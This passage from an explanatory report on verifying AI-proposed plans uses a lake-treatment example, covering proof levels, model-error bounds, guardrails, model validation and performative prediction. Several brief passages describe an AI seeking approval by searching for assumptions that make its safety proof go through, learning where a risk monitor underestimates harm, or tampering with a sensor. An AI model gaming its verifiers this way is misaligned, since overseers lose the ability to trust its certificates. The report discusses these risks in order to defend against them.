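| The exact transition chances | 249 | 387 |

More data can bring the bounds close to the last row but not past it. The remaining gap exists because the causal model is unknown. Assuming a model closes the gap, but the resulting policy can perform badly if the assumption is wrong. In Frozen Lake, another simulated environment, policies computed with the Gumbel-max assumption had an average worst-case score of −4.8 across the possible causal models, compared with 34.6 for policies computed with the bounds.

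The same method finds the fewest decisions that would have had to change for a better result. On one path that ended in a fire, changing a single move avoided the fire in most of the alternatives but never reached the goal. Changing two moves reached the goal in over 60% of the alternatives. After a bad summer, a lake manager could use this kind of analysis to choose which of the AI's decisions to question.

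These queries are harder to check than ordinary ones. Kazemi and Paoletti estimate the probabilities from random simulations. They exclude queries nested inside other queries because the number of simulations needed grows exponentially with nesting depth. *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2023) takes a symbolic approach to infinite sequences of events and outlines procedures for deciding whether a given sequence satisfies a counterfactual formula.

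### The verifier scale

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on eleven levels, by the strength of the guarantee each provides.

| Level | Kind of verifier | At the lake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee | The AI's developer vouches for the plan |
| 1 | Improvised tests | Someone simulates a few summers |
| 2 | A standard set of tests | Every plan faces the same 50 simulated summers |
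| 3 | Tests generated at random from a template | The weather varies at random |
| 4 | An automated search for failures, based on the system's responses | A program looks for weather that defeats the plan |
| 5 | The same search, also using the system's internal states | The program looks inside the AI as well |
| 6 | Probabilistic inference that would cover every case if it ran forever | Simulation continues for as long as the budget lasts |
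| 7 | Levels 5 and 6 combined | Simulation starts with the most worrying summers |
| 8 | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered at any time | The report also states how much the simulations could have missed |
| 9 | A sound bound on the probability of failure | Model checking proves at least 0.950 in the worst case |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check | The three-line certificate proves at least 0.928 |

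Strong guarantees need level 8, 9 or 10. Simulation with a stated margin of error seems closest to level 8. If the lake stays clear in 9,500 of 10,000 simulated summers, the estimated probability of a clear summer is 0.95, with a one-sided 95% lower bound of about 0.946. That margin covers only random variation between simulated summers, not differences between the simulated lake and the real one.

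Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof that no person could follow. People then have to trust that code, the claim and the world model.

### Adding model error

All the bounds so far are about the model. Suppose the AI looks after the lake for a year. In any week, provided the lake has followed the model until then, the chance that it departs from the model is at most 0.001. As with the ten-step plan earlier, the weekly chances multiply, so the lake follows the model for all 52 weeks with probability at least:

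0.999⁵² = 0.949

If the plan is certain to succeed in the model, it succeeds at the real lake whenever the lake follows the model. The guarantee is therefore 0.949, which meets the required 0.90.

Now suppose the proof gives only 0.95, the worst case for the mixers. (Blooms form only in summer, so extending the plan to a year doesn't change this figure.) Imagine the model and the real lake running side by side. The real plan can fail only if the plan fails in the model, which has a chance of at most 0.05, or if the lake departs from the model, which has a chance of at most 1 − 0.949 = 0.051. Adding the two gives the most that the chance of failure can be, so the chance of success is at least:

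1 − 0.05 − 0.051 = 0.899

The plan just misses 0.90. It would pass if the verifier multiplied 0.95 by 0.949, which gives 0.902. Multiplying is valid only if departures from the model are no more likely in years when the plan would otherwise have worked than in other years. In the worst case, every departure happens in a year when the plan would have worked and makes it fail. A verifier should therefore subtract rather than multiply, unless someone can justify the assumption.

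Halving the weekly error to 0.0005 would raise the safe bound to 0.924. Longer plans have weaker guarantees. At a weekly error of 0.001, even a plan that is certain to succeed in the model has a guarantee below 0.90 if it lasts 106 weeks or more.

The figure of 0.001 also needs evidence. Showing with 95% confidence that errors are this rare would take about 3,000 weeks of observation without one, which is nearly 58 years at one lake. Those weeks must also resemble the ones in the plan. Delgrange describes a warehouse robot trained mainly in one corridor. If its model predicts that a rarely visited shortcut is safe and quick, the robot may take it and meet forklifts that the model leaves out. An error rate measured in the corridor doesn't apply to the shortcut. Delgrange suggests measuring the model's error separately for each part of the environment and having the verifier mark poorly explored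 routes as uncertified.

### Bounding harm over several theories

A single error rate covers every way in which the model could be wrong. If the doubt is about which of several models is right, a verifier can check them all. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the highest risk estimate among the models that remain plausible. An average over all the models could be low even when the correct model's estimate is high. Using the highest estimate from any model is safe, but it makes the result depend on the most far-fetched one.

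Suppose lake scientists have three theories about how much the treatment raises the risk of a fish kill. The limit is 0.015.

| Theory | Probability, given the data | Rise in risk |
|---|---|---|
| A: buffering protects the fish | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| B: aluminium also harms young fish | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| C: storms stir the aluminium up again | 0.01 | 0.30 |

The average rise, weighted by probability, is 0.0147. The treatment would pass, although it would be a disaster if theory C were true.

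Under the cautious rule, the verifier ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The verifier then uses the highest risk among the kept theories.

| α | Theories kept | Highest rise in risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | A | 0.01 | Passes |
| 0.05 | A and B | 0.03 | Fails |
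| 0.004 | A, B and C | 0.30 | Fails |

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the verifier never discards the true theory. In that case, the highest risk that any remaining theory assigns to an action is at least the action's true risk, for every action at every time.

The proof uses W, which is 1 divided by the current probability of the true theory. When the data come from that theory, W is a supermartingale, meaning that it doesn't rise on average. Bengio and colleagues compare W to the price of a share on which nobody can expect to make money. If the price had more than a 5% chance of reaching 20 times its starting value, buying the share and waiting for that rise would be profitable on average. So with probability at least 0.95, the true theory's probability never falls below one twentieth of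 its starting value. For example, if the theory's probability starts at 0.1, this bound keeps it at 0.005 or above, and any α below 0.005 doesn't exclude the theory.

The result holds even when the AI's own actions change what data it sees. A simpler rule is to pick the theory with the largest product of probability and risk. Here that is theory A, and the treatment passes. This rule is valid only when the observations are independent samples from a fixed source, and only after enough observations, a number the theorem doesn't give.

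The most important assumption is that the true theory is on the list. If the treatment harms fish by a route that none of the theories includes, no choice of α helps. A longer list is more likely to include the truth, but each theory then starts with a smaller probability. With 1,000 equally likely theories and δ at 0.05, α has to be below 0.00005, so the verifier must account for very improbable dangers.

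The list can also include theories about the measurements. One theory might define harm as a bloom in the lake, and another as a bloom recorded by the sensor. Until the sensor fails, both theories fit the data equally well. A small enough α will probably keep both on the list, so the verifier can block the first attempt to tamper with the sensor if tampering counts as harm under the first theory.

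Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. Some levers paid more on average than others, but the machine exploded if a single payout was too high. The agent didn't know which features of a lever made it pay well and had to learn this from its winnings over at most 25 pulls. Before each pull, a guardrail blocked any lever whose estimated chance of causing an explosion was above a limit. The researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting.

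With α close to 0, where the theorem guarantees safety, the cautious guardrail blocked nearly everything, so the agent seldom died but earned little. At large values of α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of levers that had a 50% chance of exploding, and with α close to 1 it blocked little and the agent often died. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the average risk, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

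Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many deaths when the limit was 0.1 per pull. If every pull carries that risk, the chance of dying within 25 pulls is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 0.93. A plan of many steps therefore needs a much lower limit per step. To keep the total risk over 52 weeks to 0.10, the weekly limit would have to be about 0.002.

Bengio and colleagues leave several problems open. Some theories may keep predicting harm from harmless actions however much data arrives, and nobody has bounded how much this would restrict the AI. If a neural network approximates the probabilities, the AI proposing the actions might learn to find cases where the network underestimates the risk.

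### What cheap proof changes

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that strong guarantees were very costly even for simple properties of software, because they required scarce expert labour. They expected AI to take over much of that work, as it since has in mathematics.

In September 2026, agents running on an Anthropic model produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. This took 11 days and 13 million lines of Lean, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). Two months later, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described how 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, with a third as much output and a proof a seventh as long. In October, a company used dozens of agents to check the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills about 15,000 pages. This took 24 days and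 43.1 million lines, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026).

If AI can do this, finding a barrier function for a lake model probably won't be the main obstacle for much longer. Nobody will read 43 million lines, but level 9 doesn't require anyone to.

However, a better proof can't make up for a doubtful model. An AI might improve the year-long plan and raise the proved figure from 0.95 towards 1, but the deduction of 0.051 for model error would stay the same, because it depends on how lakes behave. The theorems about Fermat's equation and finite groups need no such deduction, since they rest on definitions rather than measurements.

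In the work on finite groups, Axiom counted 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record that its team had to resolve, including a problem in the published argument for one major theorem. Writing out a safety argument in Lean could similarly reveal a missing step or an unstated assumption, but it would not reveal that the causal model lacks an arrow from acidity to gills.

If proofs take little effort to produce, an AI could also use them to show which premises matter, by finding how far each one can change before the claim fails. In the range model, the mixers keep the chance of a clear summer at 0.90 or more as long as the monthly chance of a bloom with the mixers running is at most 0.22. The range from the records goes up only to 0.10, so the claim would hold even if the true chance were somewhat above that range. But a weekly model error of 0.001 is already slightly too high for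 the claim to hold, so any money for more fieldwork should go toward the model error.

The same ability creates a risk, because an AI seeking approval for its plan could try thousands of combinations of assumptions until it finds one from which the claim follows. The proof would be valid, and each assumption might look reasonable on its own. In the experiment that Martin describes, people fixed the 60 statements to prove and the definitions in them before the agents started. For a lake, reviewers should likewise settle the model, the ranges and the error rate before the search for a proof begins, and treat any later change as a new proposal.

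## Testing the model of an environmental system

So far, every bound for the lake describes only the model. Learning whether real fish would survive requires comparing the model with real lakes, and some methods of comparison give much better evidence than others.

### Three kinds of check

Modellers use the word "validation" for several checks that have little in common.

| Check | Question | At the lake |
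|---|---|---|
| Code against equations | Does the program calculate what the modeller intended? | Programmers work out a simple case by hand and compare the answers |
| Model against past data | Does the model reproduce the records? | The model gives 0.90 for the managers' treated summers |
| Model against a new intervention | Does the model predict what happens when people act differently? | Somebody treats lakes whatever the winter was like and counts the clear summers |

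A certificate is a claim about what will happen when an AI acts, so it requires checking the model against a new intervention. The other two checks can expose a bad model, but passing them doesn't support that claim.

Checking the code is the easiest part of testing a model. Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, argue that people can do this with a high degree of confidence, and that the major bottleneck is testing the mathematical model itself. But Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, warns that some program errors appear only in unusual circumstances. A lake program that works at ordinary doses may still have an error that shows up at three times those doses.

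A match with past data is weaker evidence than it looks, because modellers adjust uncertain numbers until the model fits, which is called calibration. Modellers often guard against this by calibrating the model on half of the data and testing it on the other half. In *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (1994), Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz object that the model typically does badly on the second half and the modellers then adjust it again, so the test becomes more calibration.

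Even if the lake model predicted the second half of the summers well, that would prove little, because those summers come from the same managers with the same habits. A model that gives treatment a 0.90 chance of success would match them almost perfectly. Its error would appear only when somebody treated the lake after wet and dry winters alike and the success rate fell to 0.825.

Two errors in a model can also cancel out. Suppose the usual dose of salts removes 60 units of phosphorus and the sediment returns 10 over the summer, a net fall of 50. A model in which the salts remove 80 units and the sediment returns 30 gives the same net fall, so it matches the records for every summer with the usual dose. If half the dose removes half as much, the true fall is 30 − 10 = 20, but the model predicts 40 − 30 = 10. One careful trial at half the dose could therefore reveal an error that would not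 show up in records at the usual dose, however many years they covered.

### The argument that verification is impossible

Oreskes and colleagues wrote partly in response to work on Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US government proposed to store nuclear waste. Agencies were using models of groundwater and rock chemistry to judge whether such sites would be safe. The Department of Energy defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". Oreskes and colleagues argue that nobody can determine this for a natural system.

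The argument depends on a distinction between closed and open systems. In a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, the stated terms include everything that matters. Natural systems are open, because something outside the model can always affect the result. A writer might sincerely promise to stay at home and work if it rains, then have to go out in the rain because of a death in the family. A model can fail in the same way, by leaving out a possibility.

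A failed prediction shows that something is wrong, but often not what. If a lake blooms despite treatment, the causal graph may be wrong, the crew may have spread the salts unevenly, or someone may have mismeasured the lake's volume. Nor does a correctly predicted clear summer show that the lake model is right, because other models would have predicted it too.

Models also need inputs that nobody has fully measured. For example, a lake model has to include the phosphorus that the sediment releases. Researcher Brian Huser says in *Controlling phosphorus pollution*, a page from the Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences (SLU), that there is currently no way to determine what the natural level of this release would be.

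Finally, a model that fits the past may not predict the future. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that compared the predictions of earlier models of water systems with what had happened since. None of the models had been accurate, usually because the modellers had misunderstood the system or had not foreseen a change in it. In several cases, they had calibrated the model on too short a period to cover the natural range of conditions.

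Oreskes and colleagues argue that observations can still confirm a model to a degree, and that more numerous and varied observations provide stronger confirmation. They therefore disagree with researchers who thought it wasteful to test a model outside the conditions that regulators care about. A lake model that also predicts what happens at half the dose, or in a much warmer year, deserves more trust than one that has passed the same test ten times.

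### The reply that a model need only be good enough

Rykiel replies that validation shows a model is acceptable for its intended use because it meets a stated standard of performance in stated conditions, and that it was never meant to establish truth. The tester has to state the purpose, the standard and the conditions beforehand, and Rykiel thinks the most common problem with ecological models is that nobody states the standard. Parker's *Model Evaluation* (2020) develops the related view that people should judge models by their adequacy for particular purposes.

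For example, suppose a lake model's figures are always within 0.03 of the truth. The model is accurate enough to justify approving treatment after a dry winter, since 0.95 − 0.03 = 0.92. But it can't show that the rise in risk to the fish stays within the limit, because that limit is smaller than 0.03.

Climate scientists already work this way. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how they evaluated the CMIP6 models, a large international collection of climate models. They gave some models less weight or left them out when estimating future warming, but kept them when estimating certain other quantities.

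Oreskes and colleagues anticipated this reply and asked who decides what is adequate. They quoted a hydrologist who suggested changing a standard to something "more plausible yet still acceptable" if the data can't support a prediction accurate enough to meet it. At the lake, that could mean relaxing the limit on fish kills because the original limit was too hard to test.

The reply seems right about what a certificate needs. A claim that a lake will stay clear with probability at least 0.90 requires a limit on one kind of error, not a true model. But Rykiel also accepts that a model can predict well with the wrong mechanisms, and such a model is dangerous when an AI uses it to choose actions. The model with two cancelling errors is adequate for forecasting at the usual dose but not for choosing a dose, which is another reason to list the actions that a model covers. The reply also doesn't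 remove the problem of future change.

### What old records can refute

New trials are slow, and operators often already have years of records. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) works out what can be learned from such records when nobody knows why people acted as they did. A digital twin is a simulator that predicts how a real system will respond to different actions. Cornish and colleagues call it correct if, for every starting condition and every series of actions, its runs produce each result as often as the real system would.

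Records alone provably can't establish that a model of an environmental system is accurate if people sometimes acted differently from the plan being tested, because the records don't show what the plan would have done in those cases. For example, in a fleet of cars, braking hard stops those with new brake pads but makes those with old pads skid. The drivers know how old their pads are, so mostly those with new pads brake hard, and nobody records the age of the pads. A simulator in which hard braking always works matches these records, so it looks better than a more accurate one that includes the skids and doesn't match them.

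Records can still support a simulator if somebody chose the actions at random or if the recorded history fully determines what happens next. The second condition may hold for a dosing pump, but not for a lake.

Records can still refute a simulator, because the missing results can change an average only by a limited amount. Without data on the winters, the lake records put the chance of a clear summer under treatment between 0.45 and 0.95. A simulator that gives 0.30 is therefore wrong, whatever the managers knew. The records are consistent with a simulator that gives 0.90 and with one that gives 0.825, but the proposal passes at 0.90 and fails at 0.825.

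The width of the range equals the share of cases in which people did not take the action, so it helps to look at groups in which most people did. After dry winters, managers treated 400 of 500 lakes, and 380 of the treated lakes stayed clear. Even if the managers also responded to something unrecorded, the chance of a clear summer with treatment is between 380/500 = 0.76 and 480/500 = 0.96. After wet winters, when managers rarely treated lakes, the chance is between 0.14 and 0.94. Cornish and colleagues extend this method to plans of several steps by grouping cases by how they had developed up to the point where people departed from the plan.

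The test also has to allow for sampling error. It rejects a simulator only if the simulator's average lies outside the range by more than two margins, one for the records and one for the simulated runs. If α is the permitted chance of a false rejection and n the number of cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives each margin as:

margin = √( ln(2/α) / 2n )

With α at 0.05, the margin is about 0.043 for 1,000 recorded summers and 0.014 for 10,000 simulated ones. Without the winters, the test rejects a simulator that gives less than 0.45 − 0.043 − 0.014 = 0.393. It would reject a simulator for being too optimistic about treatment only if the simulator gave more than 0.95 + 0.043 + 0.014 = 1.007, which is impossible for a probability. Other, less conservative ways of calculating the margins would reject a simulator that gave 0.98, but no test of this kind could reject one that gave 0.90.

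Cornish and colleagues tried the test on the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body. They used hospital records of 11,677 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and looked at doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure in the first four hours of intensive care. They used 5% of the patients to choose 1,442 hypotheses. Each hypothesis was that Pulse's average for some quantity, in some group of patients under some treatment, was not too low or not too high. They then tested the hypotheses on the other patients, keeping the chance of any false rejection to at most 5%.

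The test found errors in 10 of the 14 quantities. The table shows the four quantities with the most rejections, and the results of applying older bounds to all patients together instead of to separate groups.

| Quantity | Rejected, new bounds | Rejected, older bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Chloride in the blood | 24 of 94 | 1 of 46 |
| Sodium in the blood | 21 of 94 | 9 of 46 |
| Potassium in the blood | 13 of 94 | 0 of 46 |
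| Skin temperature | 10 of 86 | 9 of 46 |

Pulse consistently gave chloride and skin temperature values that were too low, and sodium and glucose values that were too high. Developers can use these errors to decide where to look, and doctors can use them to decide which outputs to distrust. The errors don't show that the other four quantities are right.

Comparing Pulse's figures directly with the records would have been misleading. One pair of cases concerned bicarbonate, another substance in the blood. The test proved Pulse's figures wrong in one case, even though they were closer to the recorded averages there than in the other. Hidden differences between patients could have explained the wider gap in the other case.

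The test assumes the system will continue to behave as it did in the records. For a lake, the test is most useful as a cheap way to discard bad models before paying for a trial.

### How many treatments a trial needs

Suppose an operator treats lakes regardless of the winter, and every treated lake stays clear that summer. If the true chance of a clear summer were only 0.90, the chance of n clear summers in a row would be 0.90ⁿ. This first falls below 0.05 at n = 29, so 29 successes in 29 independent trials show with 95% confidence that the chance is at least 0.90.

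Fish kills are rarer, so they take longer to test. After a dry winter, the untreated risk is 0.01 and the permitted rise is 0.015, so the risk with treatment may be at most 0.025. Since 0.975¹¹⁹ is just under 0.05, the operator needs 119 treatments without a fish kill to pass the test. The treatment would probably fail even though its true risk of 0.02 is acceptable, because the chance of 119 treatments without a kill is 0.98¹¹⁹, or about 9%.

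| Claim | Trials needed with no failures | True figure | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% of summers clear | 29 | 0.95 | 23% |
| Fish-kill risk at most 0.05 | 59 | 0.02 | 30% |
| Fish-kill risk at most 0.025 | 119 | 0.02 | 9% |

An operator might want a looser limit because doubling the permitted risk halves the number of trials, as the middle row shows. A larger trial that allows some failures would give a good treatment a fair chance without loosening the limit. By a standard approximation, a trial with an 80% chance of approving the treatment would need about 180 summers for the bloom claim and about 5,600 for the fish claim. The larger figure assumes that the untreated risk is already known. If the trial has to measure the rise from 0.01 to 0.02 directly, it needs about 7,300 treated lakes and as many untreated ones.

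The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the operator treats 29 lakes in one region in the same spring, after the same winter. If that winter was dry, each lake has a 0.95 chance of staying clear, and there is a 23% chance that all 29 do. Since half of all winters are dry, a policy of treating every year would pass the test about 11% of the time. Its true chance of success is 0.825, and a policy with that chance should pass at most 5% of the time. If each lake were treated after a different, independent winter, the policy would pass less than 1% of the time.

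Nobody is likely to treat thousands of lakes, even in stages, to approve one plan. An operator can instead test the steps that lead to the harm, by measuring dissolved aluminium in a few dozen treated lakes and comparing it with the model's prediction and with the level that harms trout in a tank. Each measurement shows how close the lake came to the harmful level, whereas a count of fish kills records only whether one happened. But the measurements test only the routes to harm that the model includes, while a count of dead fish also covers routes that nobody thought of.

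### What treated lakes have shown

People have treated lakes with aluminium salts for decades. Huser, Egemose and colleagues (2016), in *Longevity and effectiveness of aluminum addition to reduce sediment phosphorus release*, reviewed 114 treated lakes to find out how long the improvement in water quality lasted. They measured success by the fall in phosphorus near the surface, so the review can't settle the question about fish. Even if nobody had seen a fish kill at any of the 114 lakes, that would show only that the risk is below about 0.026, and this bound is just over the limit.

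The improvement lasted 11 years on average, ranging from 0 to 45. It lasted 21 years in deep lakes whose water forms layers and 5.7 years in shallow lakes whose water mixes often. A model that had passed every test on deep lakes could therefore be badly wrong about a shallow one. Rykiel calls finding out where else a tested model applies "qualification", and for lakes this would have to include checking the model at different depths.

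These figures also mean that treating one lake every spring for 29 years would not give an operator 29 independent trials, because the salts from earlier years would still be active.

Three variables explained most of the variation in how long treatments lasted: the dose (47%), the size of the surrounding catchment relative to the lake (32%), and an index of the lake's shape (3%). Huser and colleagues suspected that other factors also mattered, including bottom-feeding fish in shallow lakes, but had too little data to include them. The model was fitted to past treatments in which managers chose the doses. If better-funded projects used larger doses and also did more to reduce pollution, the 47% would overstate the effect of a larger dose alone.

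The treatment of Cedar Lake in Minneapolis lasted 11 years instead of the expected 5.3, according to the magazine LakeLine (2017). The city had also reduced the phosphorus entering the lake from outside by 49%, compared with between 1% and 13% at three nearby lakes, and the article concludes that this probably doubled the life of the treatment. The explanation is plausible, but a single lake that had both the treatment and the phosphorus reduction can't confirm it. The original estimate could also have been wrong, as Oreskes and colleagues would point out.

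### Cats and rabbits on Macquarie Island

On Macquarie Island, between New Zealand and Antarctica, an intervention achieved its aim but was followed by serious damage elsewhere in the ecosystem. Sailors and settlers had brought cats and rabbits there in the nineteenth century. By 1978, about 130,000 rabbits were stripping the vegetation. That year, managers released the Myxoma virus, which kills rabbits. Rabbit numbers eventually fell to about 20,000 and the plants recovered, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Lessons learned from devastating effects of cat eradication on Macquarie Island*. With fewer rabbits to eat, the cats turned to seabirds. Managers began to eradicate the cats in 1985 and killed the last one in 2000. Several seabird species soon returned or began to breed there, but rabbit numbers rose quickly and the vegetation suffered again.

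Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues (2009), in *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island*, attributed the damage to the removal of the cats. Dowding, Murphy and colleagues, in *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island*, disagreed. The supply of the virus became irregular in 1999, the laboratory made its last batch in 2000, and that batch expired in 2002, so the cats and the virus disappeared at about the same time. The vegetation had also been recovering for two decades, which gave the rabbits plenty to eat, and warmer autumns may have helped their young survive.

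Dowding and colleagues also objected to the statistics. The original analysis recorded the virus only as present or absent, so it couldn't reflect a dwindling supply of the virus. In the full data set, which included years before the virus, the best predictors of rabbit numbers were the virus and rainfall, and the cats mattered only if the analysts left the virus out. Rabbits had also been plentiful in the years before 1978, when there were cats but no virus.

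Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues argued in their reply, *Management implications of the Macquarie Island trophic cascade revisited*, that cats had eaten more seabirds in those earlier years and had come to depend on rabbits only later. They repeated the analysis using the number of rabbits that staff had shot with virus-soaked pellets each year, and assumed that the virus had almost no effect from 2003 on. The absence of cats still accounted for about 20,000 extra rabbits by one set of counts and 40,000 by another. They described the effect of the virus as small.

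This last point is doubtful. The reported virus effect is for a single pellet hit, while the cat effect is for all the cats together. Based on the reported figures for the lower set of counts, about 485 hits in a year would cancel out the loss of the cats (0.165 / 0.00034), and the scale on the chart of yearly hits goes up to 1,600. In the higher set of counts, the virus effect was not statistically significant.

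The rabbit counts are also uncertain. Copson, Brothers and Skira (1981), in *Distribution and Abundance of the Rabbit, Oryctolagus cuniculus (L.)*, report that monitoring began at 12 two-hectare sites, together about 0.2% of the island. Staff added more sites after 2004. Dowding and colleagues note that rabbit numbers returned to their 1978 level only if the new sites are included. At the original sites, numbers reached about half that level.

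The two causes may interact. Dowding and colleagues suggest that cats and the virus had a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, because the disease blinds rabbits and makes them easier to catch. Soucy's mathematical model of the island, in *Cats, Rabbits, Birds, and Viruses, Oh My!*, contains an effect in the opposite direction. With a fixed number of cats, the virus spreads less easily, because there are fewer rabbits to infect and the cats eat some infected rabbits before they can pass it on. To find out how the effects combine, researchers would need years with a reliable supply of virus but no cats. Bergstrom and colleagues acknowledge that they also have no data for years with neither cats nor the virus.

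The loss of the cats probably contributed to the damage, but the evidence doesn't show how much. The case also shows that listing a side effect isn't enough. The 1996 plan for removing the cats recognised that rabbits might increase, and it set aside money for the virus to control them. When the eradication began, nobody knew that the virus would become unavailable. A certificate for the plan would have had to list the supply of the virus as an assumption, and a reviewer could then have asked how many laboratories made it.

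### Why ARIA looks for consistency

According to Ammann's plan for ARIA, the British research agency, the programme may have to check scientific models for consistency instead of correctness in fields such as climate and ecology, because the evidence is of many kinds and the causal structure is uncertain. On Macquarie Island, the evidence includes rabbit counts, satellite images, the contents of cats' stomachs and records of virus-soaked pellets, and experts still disagree about the main cause.

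For these fields, Ammann's goal is to make complex models easier to audit and more useful to decision-makers, not to achieve "certified autonomy". A certificate that let an AI treat a lake by itself would therefore go beyond the programme's goal for ecological models.

A consistency check can still be useful. Anyone who claims that cats were keeping rabbit numbers down has to explain why there were so many rabbits before 1978, when the cats were there too. Bergstrom and colleagues explain that the cats were eating seabirds. In a formal model, they would have to state this as an assumption, and others could compare it with the records of what cats ate.

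But the rabbit counts from Macquarie Island could fit both a model in which cats mainly limited rabbit numbers and one in which the virus mainly limited them. The two models would give different predictions for another island where managers planned to remove the cats and had a reliable supply of the virus.

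## Testing the model of a social system

People may change what they do when they learn of a policy or hear a forecast, whereas aluminium salts bind phosphorus whether or not anybody expects the treatment. In a social system, one person's gain can also be another's loss. A trial can measure these effects only if its designers plan for them.

### How people adapt to a policy

Suppose the AI treats the lake after every dry winter, and nearby farmers notice that they can count on the salts and stop limiting their fertiliser. The 0.95 chance of a clear summer comes from years when nobody could be sure the managers would act. If the extra fertiliser lowered that chance to 0.89, the plan would miss the required 0.90, even though the salts worked as before.

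Economists call this problem the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships estimated under one policy are a poor guide to the effects of another, because they depend partly on what people expect the policy to be. The standard example is inflation. In some past data, unemployment was lower when inflation was higher. But if a government deliberately raises inflation to create jobs, workers and firms come to expect it and set wages to match, and the extra jobs disappear.

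The lake model mistakenly omits an arrow from the policy to the farmers' use of fertiliser. A single unexpected treatment and a standing promise to treat are different interventions, even if the crew does the same thing in both cases. If 29 surprise treatments were each followed by a clear summer, that would support only a claim about surprise treatments. To test the policy, someone has to announce it and then wait long enough for people to adjust.

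Economists often respond by modelling what people want and know, assuming that these change less than behaviour does. A model of the farmers might include crop prices, the cost of fertiliser and the fine for polluting the lake. It can predict the effects of a policy that nobody has tried, but the accuracy of the prediction depends on how well the model describes the farmers' motives. A verifier that considers a set of possible behaviours doesn't need to model motives, but the set must include what the farmers would do once they know about the policy.

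### Predictions that change the outcome

People can also respond to a prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts.

Suppose 900 people would visit the lake's beach on a fine Sunday, and the AI starts to publish forecasts of the crowd. Many people dislike crowds, so for every two visitors in the forecast, one person stays at home:

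visitors = 900 − 0.5 × forecast

Based on past Sundays, the AI forecasts 900 visitors, but 450 come. Its developers retrain it on that result, and it forecasts 450, but 675 come. As retraining continues, the next three Sundays bring 563, 619 and 591 visitors, and the forecasts settle at 600, the only forecast that is still accurate after people have read it. Perdomo and colleagues call this performative stability, meaning that the predictions match the outcomes that result from acting on them rather than those in the old records.

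Retraining doesn't always lead to a stable forecast. Suppose 1,320 people would come without a forecast, and each visitor in the forecast keeps 1.2 people away. A forecast of 600 would come true. But if the AI first forecasts 700, only 480 people come. It then forecasts 480, and 744 come. When it forecasts 744, only 427 come. The swings get wider because each extra visitor in the forecast changes the real crowd by more than one person. In this example, retraining settles only if that change is less than one person. Perdomo and colleagues prove similar conditions for a much wider class of predictors.

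*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies retraining when a model strongly influences what it predicts. Hardt assumes that the predicted quantity has at least a small component that the model doesn't affect, such as the intrinsic quality of an item that a website ranks. Hardt argues that retraining tends towards this component even when the model's influence is far larger. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes extensions in which people influence their neighbours or lose trust in a forecaster who has been wrong.

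A stable prediction can still do harm. Suppose a lender charges more interest to borrowers with a higher predicted risk, and the extra interest makes some of them default:

default rate = 0.05 + 0.5 × predicted default rate

The stable prediction is 0.10. The lender predicted that 10% would default, and 10% did. But only 5% would have defaulted at the lowest interest rate, so the predictions caused half of the defaults. A reviewer can't detect this by comparing the predictions with the outcomes, because the outcomes already include the effect of the predictions.

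The model must therefore include the prediction as a variable, with an arrow to what people do. To measure this effect, a lender could ignore the predictions for a random sample of borrowers, and the town could withhold the beach forecast on randomly chosen Sundays.

### One person's treatment and another's outcome

Most trials assume that treating one person doesn't affect anybody else. Statisticians call it interference when this assumption fails. Job seekers, for example, compete for the same jobs. If a counsellor helps one of them get a job that someone in the comparison group would have had, an ordinary trial counts a success in the treated group and a failure in the comparison group, although total employment hasn't changed.

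*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) describes a trial in France designed to detect such effects. The programme was for young people with at least two years of higher education who had been out of work for six months or more. Private agencies gave each participant a dedicated adviser, who was supposed to meet them every week. People who were not offered the programme kept the ordinary help of the public employment service.

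The researchers first randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of eligible job seekers who would be offered the programme: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They then drew lots within each market to choose who would receive an offer. The 0% markets show what happens without the programme, so the researchers could compare job seekers there with those who received no offer but lived in a programme area.

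Write Y(1, p) for the chance that someone with an offer has a stable job after eight months, when a share p of the eligible people in the area have offers. Write Y(0, p) for the same chance without an offer, and Y(0, 0) for an area without the programme. According to a 2013 summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials of social programmes, the differences in percentage points were:

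Y(1, p) − Y(0, p) = 2.5

Y(0, p) − Y(0, 0) = −2.1

Adding the two gives the effect of an offer compared with no programme at all:

Y(1, p) − Y(0, 0) = 2.5 − 2.1 = 0.4

An ordinary trial measures only the gap of 2.5 between people with offers and people without. Most of that gap came from the people without offers doing worse.

### A certificate for job counselling

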